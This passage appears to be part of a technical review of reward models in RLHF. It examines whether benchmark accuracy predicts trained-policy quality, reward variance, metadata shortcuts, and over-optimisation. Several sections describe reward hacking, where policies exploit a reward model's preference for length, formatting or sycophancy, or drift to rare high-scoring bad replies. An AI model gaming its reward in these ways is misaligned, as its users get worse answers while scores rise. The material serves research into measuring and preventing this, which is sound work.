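The contrast between accuracy and fidelity depends heavily on RRM-32B, whose policy got worse during training while its reward kept rising. Across the six models in the table, the policy's average correlates at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.90 with fidelity, a difference too small to mean much with so few models. RRM-32B is still a useful warning, because the problem was visible in its fidelity score but not in its accuracy.

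Smaller changes in fidelity predict little about the policy's performance. Training on verdicts alone raised the 8B model's fidelity by 0.9 points but lowered its policy's average by 0.5. It lowered the 14B model's fidelity by 4.4 points, yet the policy's average rose by 0.3. More clearly, training on both reasons and verdicts gave the best policy at both sizes. Training on reasons could help with pragmatic tasks, where the right reason often lies in the conversation, as with the user who needed sympathy. But the reference has to contain that reason, and Lai and colleagues told Gemini to prioritize objective errors over tone and style when reviewers disagreed.

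### Accuracy for individual users and cultures

A general benchmark may be a poor guide when people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to meet those criteria and another to avoid them. For a question about a problem at work, one criterion was communication with the user's supervisor. The preferred reply encourages a well-planned conversation, and the rejected one covers technical matters instead.

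They tested six reward models in best-of-16 selection and PPO, with a very small policy of 0.5 billion parameters. An LLM judge scored the policy's replies against each user's criteria. The starting policy averaged 0.136:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy, % | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
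| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Across the six reward models, benchmark accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 performance and 0.37 with PPO performance. Six models in random order would produce correlations at least this high about 33% and 25% of the time, respectively, so these results are weak support for Ma and colleagues' claim that the benchmark is highly predictive. The narrow confidence intervals they report for each model's accuracy don't reduce the uncertainty from having only six models. The least accurate reward model came second on both outcomes, and without it the PPO correlation would be 0.90.

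The PPO results are also erratic. The policy trained with Skywork's 8B model scored 0.36 on questions about lifestyle but 0.04 on the arts and 0.02 on society, where the starting policy had scored 0.12 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, so some of the policies may have collapsed. In that case, the ranking of reward models partly reflects which policies happened not to collapse.

The experiment can't show whether accuracy on individual users' criteria predicts performance better than general accuracy does, because Ma and colleagues didn't compare their benchmark with a general one such as RewardBench 2. They compared it with two other personalised datasets, whose correlations with PPO results were 0.03 and 0.14.

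It also doesn't test the value of context, because the six reward models saw only the question and the reply. Ma and colleagues tested how a user description affects the accuracy of reward models that they fine-tuned by five methods. The description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for models with 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 for models with 3 billion. They didn't train policies on these reward models.

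Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, compared a specialised benchmark with a general one. Their specialised benchmark, CARB, tests whether reward models can pick the culturally appropriate reply from four, for ten cultures. They used GRPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting models on multilingual questions about different cultures. CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variance in the results, which means a correlation of at least 0.77. Accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%.

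This is the best evidence in these studies that offline accuracy can predict a context-dependent outcome if the benchmark measures the same thing as the final test. It doesn't show that the reward models understood the cultures. Zhang and colleagues found that most relied more on surface features, such as linguistic patterns or an explicit mention of a culture, than on the cultural content. A benchmark can still predict the result if the same shortcut works on both the benchmark and the final test. The outcome tests also cover a good deal of factual knowledge, which is different from tact.

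### How far to trust the correlations

Most of these correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few reward models. The 95% intervals below use a standard approximation that depends on the number of models and assumes they are independent. Many of the models share a starting model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Study and measure | Reward models | Outcome | Correlation | 95% interval |
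|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, benchmark score | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, first group only | 9 | PPO | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | 7 | PPO | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity | 7 | PPO | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CARB accuracy | 17 | GRPO | 0.77 or more | 0.47 to 0.91, if 0.77 |
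| Ma and colleagues, accuracy (rank correlation) | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy (rank correlation) | 6 | PPO | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

A narrow range of accuracy also lowers a correlation, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. If the standard deviation of accuracy shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, a correlation of r becomes

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

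In Malik and colleagues' PPO results, the first two groups together have a correlation of 0.88. Removing the three weakened models reduces the standard deviation of the benchmark scores to 31% of its original value, which by itself should lower the correlation to about 0.5. The actual correlation, −0.26, is much lower, but its interval extends up to 0.49. Accuracy may have stopped mattering among the better reward models, or its effect may have been too small to detect with nine of them. Lai and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem, because accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied by only 3.4 points while fidelity varied by 23.4.

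Context raised accuracy by only about one or two points in the AttnRM and ComPO experiments, and none of these studies gives reason to think that differences that small predict a policy's quality.

A better measure of accuracy might predict trained-model performance more reliably. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, count ranking errors according to how much they would harm the policy's training, so the result depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, their measures usually correlated better than plain accuracy with performance after RLHF, though some of the correlations were weak.

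A further limitation is that none of these studies tested humour, implied meaning or emotional support. One of Lai and colleagues' eight tests, MultiChallenge, does cover multi-turn conversation. The policies trained on verdicts and reasons had the best overall averages, but Qwen3-14B as released produced the best policy on MultiChallenge, which scored 58.6 against 55.7 for the policy produced by the 14B model trained on reasons. Across the six reward models with published results, the correlation with the MultiChallenge score is only 0.27 for fidelity and 0.15 for accuracy.

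## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse chat model

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of replies. But a policy in training learns from the differences in score between replies it writes itself, often to prompts from another source. A reward model can therefore do well on the test and still train a poor policy. It may predict which situations attract rewarded replies without identifying which reply is better. It may rank replies correctly but score them almost equally. It may rely on information that ordinary chat doesn't provide. Training may also lead the policy to write replies unlike any in the test set.

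### Knowing the situation but not the reply

The optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp( r(x, y) / β ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding a(x), the part of the score that depends only on the situation, multiplies every result by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels, so the policy doesn't change. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the same proof for training that encourages varied output instead of closeness to a starting model, so the result isn't specific to the KL penalty.

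Pooled metrics, on the other hand, can give a lot of credit for a(x). The following example is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Take two equally large communities, one where readers reward 90% of comments and one where they reward 10%. A reward model knows only which community a comment comes from, and scores every comment 1 in the generous community and 0 in the strict one. A randomly chosen rewarded comment has a 90% chance of coming from the generous community, and a randomly chosen unrewarded comment has a 90% chance of coming from the strict one. Counting ties as half,

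AUC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

This reward model gives every reply to a prompt the same reward, so its within-prompt accuracy is 0.50, no better than guessing, and it gives the policy no training signal. A smaller difference between communities still raises the AUC above 0.50. With success rates of 55% and 45%, the same calculation gives an AUC of 0.55.

So metadata can make a reward model look better without making the policy better. At the optimum it can't make the policy worse either, but real training may not reach the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a reward without the right normalising term can make the policy's updates very noisy. To see why, take a policy that is equally likely to joke or to offer condolences, with rewards of 1 and 0. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update to the policy's preference for joking is the reward times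 +0.5 if it joked, or times −0.5 if it didn't:

| Rewards for joke and condolence | Update after a joke | Update after a condolence | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates 21 times as noisy. PPO reduces this noise by subtracting a learned prediction of the reward, though Rafailov and colleagues note that this prediction can be hard to learn. GRPO instead subtracts the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. This removes a(x) exactly, except when the outputs are whole conversations that develop differently, as in Larson's humour experiment.

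*RLPR* (2025) removes the question's contribution in another way. Its reward is based on the probability of a reference answer after the policy has written out its reasoning. This probability is higher for easy questions whatever the reasoning, so the method subtracts the probability of the same answer without any reasoning. The paper reports that training became more stable. The method also sets negative results to zero, so slightly and very unhelpful reasoning get the same reward. Removing the question's contribution may therefore not be the whole reason for the improvement.

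### Correct rankings with small gaps

A reward model that does know which reply is better can still be a poor teacher if its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues analyse this through reward variance, the variance of the scores across the replies that the policy is likely to write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such replies:

variance = ½ · average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

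Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

Their main theorem concerns the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount. This time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to improvements in the replies' true quality as well as in the reward model's scores. When all the likely replies score about the same, the policy's gradient is close to zero and its higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't quickly reach a region where learning is faster. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, but otherwise covers ordinary language models.

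Two further theorems assume a simpler policy, with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible reply. Here, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, provided it scores one good reply far above the rest and the starting policy has a reasonable chance of writing that reply. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because large score gaps between replies that a policy never writes don't help it learn. In best-of-N selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

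Razin and colleagues then tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth, and trained five reward models on its preferences. These differed in how many of their training prompts came with replies from the policy itself instead of from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For a sixth reward model, the researchers kept the true ranking but shrank the gaps:

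| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies, % | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's replies, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True ranking, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| The truth itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

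The reward model that ranked replies correctly but gave them similar scores improved the policy's true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's replies. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The published correlations are based on only six reward models, so the 95% interval for 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. One of the six was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which lowers the correlations with accuracy.

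High variance mainly helps by making training faster. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance for every policy raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match.

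A sigmoid, the function that Scott and Roberts used to turn KARMA's raw scores into probabilities, can cause low variance. In this invented case, metadata adds 3 to the raw scores of both replies:

| Input | Raw scores | Rewards | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.245 | 0.0150 |
| Conversation and metadata | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.971 and 0.924 | 0.047 | 0.0005 |

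The ranking is the same, but the gap is about a fifth of its former size. If the policy is equally likely to write either reply, the variance falls by a factor of 28.

Metadata doesn't necessarily shrink the gaps overall. If the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies and the reply gives no clue about its community, the prediction without the community's name is the average of the predictions with it. The same is true of the gap between two replies, so if the name shrinks the gap in one community, it must widen the gap in another. The policy learns more slowly only if its training prompts mostly fall where the gaps are small. This could happen if, for example, the reward model treated every chat prompt as a post in a generous community.

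One remedy is to compare each reply with others to the same prompt before applying the sigmoid. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the raw score of a reference reply, applies the sigmoid to the difference, and averages the result over several references. If the lower-scoring reply is the reference, both rows of the table have rewards of 0.73 and 0.50, because the added 3 cancels out. Multiplying every reward by a constant is less promising because, as Razin and colleagues explain, it amplifies the noise in the gradient as well as the signal. It also didn't change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

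### Features that don't carry over to chat

A shortcut can make a reward model accurate on one platform and unreliable elsewhere. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a formal definition of what it means to avoid one, called counterfactual invariance. Let T(z) be a prompt and reply in which some irrelevant feature, such as length, has the value z. The reward model is invariant to that feature if

r( T(z) ) = r( T(z′) ) for all values z and z′

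A simple test is to change only the feature and score the reply again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such counterfactual tests to search for unknown shortcuts. The method generated possible explanations for a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 50 pairs of replies, filtered them with counterfactuals, and grouped those that remained into six potential routes to reward hacking. Fine-tuning on data built from such explanations improved three reward models on two tests of bias, with little loss of general ability.

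Style-based shortcuts seem to be common in reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found style-related features inside reward models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. Suppressing those features raised accuracy on the hard questions of the RM-Bench benchmark by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Formatting features were concentrated in the early layers and transferred between models, so an LLM judge might share a reward model's preference for certain formatting, which would hide the problem in an evaluation.

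*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* describes length and an overly agreeable tone as two other common shortcuts. The paper's decoder, which recovers the prompt's intent from a reply, favoured shorter and less sycophantic replies with 87.7% accuracy. Using it in training raised reward models' accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.2% to 86.8%. As with Sun and colleagues' result, the reward models became more accurate, but the policy might not improve as much.

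A policy can easily make its replies longer, better formatted or more agreeable, so it can exploit a reward model that favours these features. It can't change metadata such as the time of posting or the name of the community, so a reward model's reliance on metadata affects the policy only if the metadata changes the ranking of replies or the gaps between their scores.

Blank metadata fields, which may have affected KARMA, could preserve or change the ranking of replies. If a blank field adds the same amount to every raw score, the ranking stays the same, although a sigmoid may shrink the gaps between scores. But a reward model might treat a blank field as if it named the "Gallows Humour" group, and prefer the parking-space joke even after the news of Tom's death. The problem wouldn't show up in its accuracy on Reddit, where the fields are never blank.

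Scott and Roberts avoid the problem by leaving metadata out, but that can create a shortcut too. In this invented example, the two communities are the same size and readers in each like jokes and condolences equally:

| Community | Share of replies that are jokes | Jokes rewarded | Condolences rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Strict | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Both together | 50% | 74% | 26% |

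Without the community's name, a reward model learns that jokes succeed far more often than condolences, and a policy trained on it will joke more. With the name, the reward model can attribute the difference to the community, so metadata can make the reply's part of the score more accurate. The name matters less if the thread already reveals the community. Training on pairs of replies from the same thread avoids this error with or without metadata, because both replies come from the same community.

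Counterfactual invariance is also too strict for some kinds of context. It is reasonable to require that the gap between two replies' scores not depend on the hour of posting. But the gap should depend on the community if one group enjoys dark jokes and another doesn't. A reward model that was invariant to the community's name would pass the test by ignoring relevant information.

### Replies the test set never contained

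A reward model can also be right about almost every reply and still fail because the policy finds the exceptions. Imagine that 9,999 in 10,000 of the starting model's replies deserve a score of 1 and get it. The remaining one, perhaps a reply with a string of laughing emoji, deserves 0 but gets 10. The average error is only 0.001, and a test set of 5,000 replies has a 61% chance of containing no such reply. The formula for the optimal policy nevertheless gives:

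| β | Share of the policy's replies that are bad |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% |

The starting model almost never writes the bad reply, but training multiplies that reply's probability by an exponential of its score. Whether a small error in the reward model matters depends on how strongly training optimizes for high scores.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises two theoretical results to the same effect. Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed that a policy trained on a reward model fitted in the standard way can fail, even though the fit converges as data grows. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the reward model succeeds if the data covers the relevant replies well enough. Skalse and colleagues (2022) found that, trivial cases aside, optimising one reward is guaranteed never to reduce another only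 if the two rewards order all policies identically, which accuracy on a sample of replies can't guarantee.

Researchers call the decline in true quality over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the ground truth instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

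True quality first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true quality, R, closely followed

R = d(α − γ·d) for best-of-N selection

R = d(α − γ·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and γ are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. In the first formula, α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and γ how soon it turns down. With α = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, best-of-N quality would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

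Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a high score may not mean high quality. One is random error in the scores. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in score reflects a gain in quality. But quality still rises with the score, so random error can explain why quality improves less than expected, though not why it declines. They attribute the decline mainly to replies outside the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned may no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range covered by the training data, but a very long answer may not be better still.

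Accuracy matters in their results. Reward models with more parameters or more data allowed higher true quality, and there was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. This is in tension with the idea that offline performance is a poor guide. However, their reward models all received the same inputs and learned from the same source of preferences, on replies from the policy. A comparison between reward models with and without metadata does not meet these conditions.

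In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the best trade-off between true quality and distance from the starting model. It acted like stopping training earlier, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest replies should help more. They calculate that doing this k times during training would add γ·d·log k to the final quality, if the constants stay the same each time.

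Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by win rates as judged by GPT-4. A correction for length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

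Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They model replies as having normally distributed quality and prove that the gain can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, raising it further adds nothing to the achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. The sensible KL limit therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

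The paper tested the predicted effect of data by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest of these models, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. More data clearly brought strongly diminishing returns, but the results can't show whether the square root of log M or log M is the better description. The paper used best-of-N selection and a reweighting of 8,192 replies per prompt to approximate the optimal policy, so it doesn't show what happens when PPO updates a policy.

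The formula also suggests that context could make a reward model learn less from its data. The value of p reflects how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to another. With 300,000 comparisons, the bound is 5.2 standard deviations of quality at p = 1 and 4.2 at p = 0.01. If extra context made a reward model treat each community as a separate problem, it would learn less from each comparison, a serious drawback with as few comments per community as KARMA had. This extrapolates from a simplified model, but it is a reason to expect that detailed context needs more data to be useful.

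Accuracy on a dataset such as UltraFeedback can miss a reward model's errors on the policy's own replies. Of the five trained reward models in Razin and colleagues' table, the one trained without any of the policy's replies had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, at 76.2%, but the lowest on the policy's own replies, at 58.7%. They found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

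### Telling the causes apart

These causes make different predictions about training, so a few measurements could distinguish them:

| Cause | Can it explain a missing benefit? | Can it explain harm? | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that reflect only the situation | Yes | Only through noisier updates | Within-prompt accuracy with and without the extra input |
| Gaps that are too small | Yes | Only through noisier updates | Reward variance across the policy's replies to its training prompts |
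| A feature that is missing or meaningless in chat | Yes | Yes, if it changes rankings | How often rankings change when only that feature changes |
| Over-optimisation | Yes, if an early gain later disappears | Yes | Human ratings, reward and KL divergence at several points in training |

In KARMA, Falcon-1B trained with metadata scored worse than the untrained model on humour, toxicity and sycophancy. If the reward had reflected only the situation, or had barely differed between replies, training should have changed the model little. Unless the harm was an accident of one run, it is more likely that the reward model ranked replies wrongly or that training over-optimised the reward.

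Under KARMA's settings, the optimal policy can make a reply at most 7.4 times as likely as before, so an error affecting one reply in 10,000 could never spread to most replies, as it could in the example with unbounded scores. A fault that is already common could still become much more common. Falcon-1B's toxicity less than doubled, which is well within this limit, but the TruthfulQA results suggest that the policies changed more than the optimal policy could.

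Human ratings at several checkpoints would help separate the two remaining explanations. If the metadata reward always ranked chat replies wrongly, ratings should fall from the start while the reward rises. If the cause is over-optimisation, ratings should improve at first and decline later. Scott and Roberts report results only for the finished policies, which could look the same in both cases.

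The two policies should also be compared at the same KL divergence from the initial policy. A reward model with larger gaps between its scores moves the policy further in the same number of steps, so the two policies may differ only because one was optimised further. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, but both policies here are trained with PPO.

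Most of the other measurements take little compute because they don't require training a policy. A researcher could sample ten replies from Falcon-1B to each of several hundred chat prompts, score them with both reward models, and calculate the variance of each model's scores. Scoring the same replies again with different subreddits and posting times would show how often the ranking depends on the metadata. Collecting human preferences on a few hundred pairs of these replies would show which reward model is more accurate on the policy's own replies.
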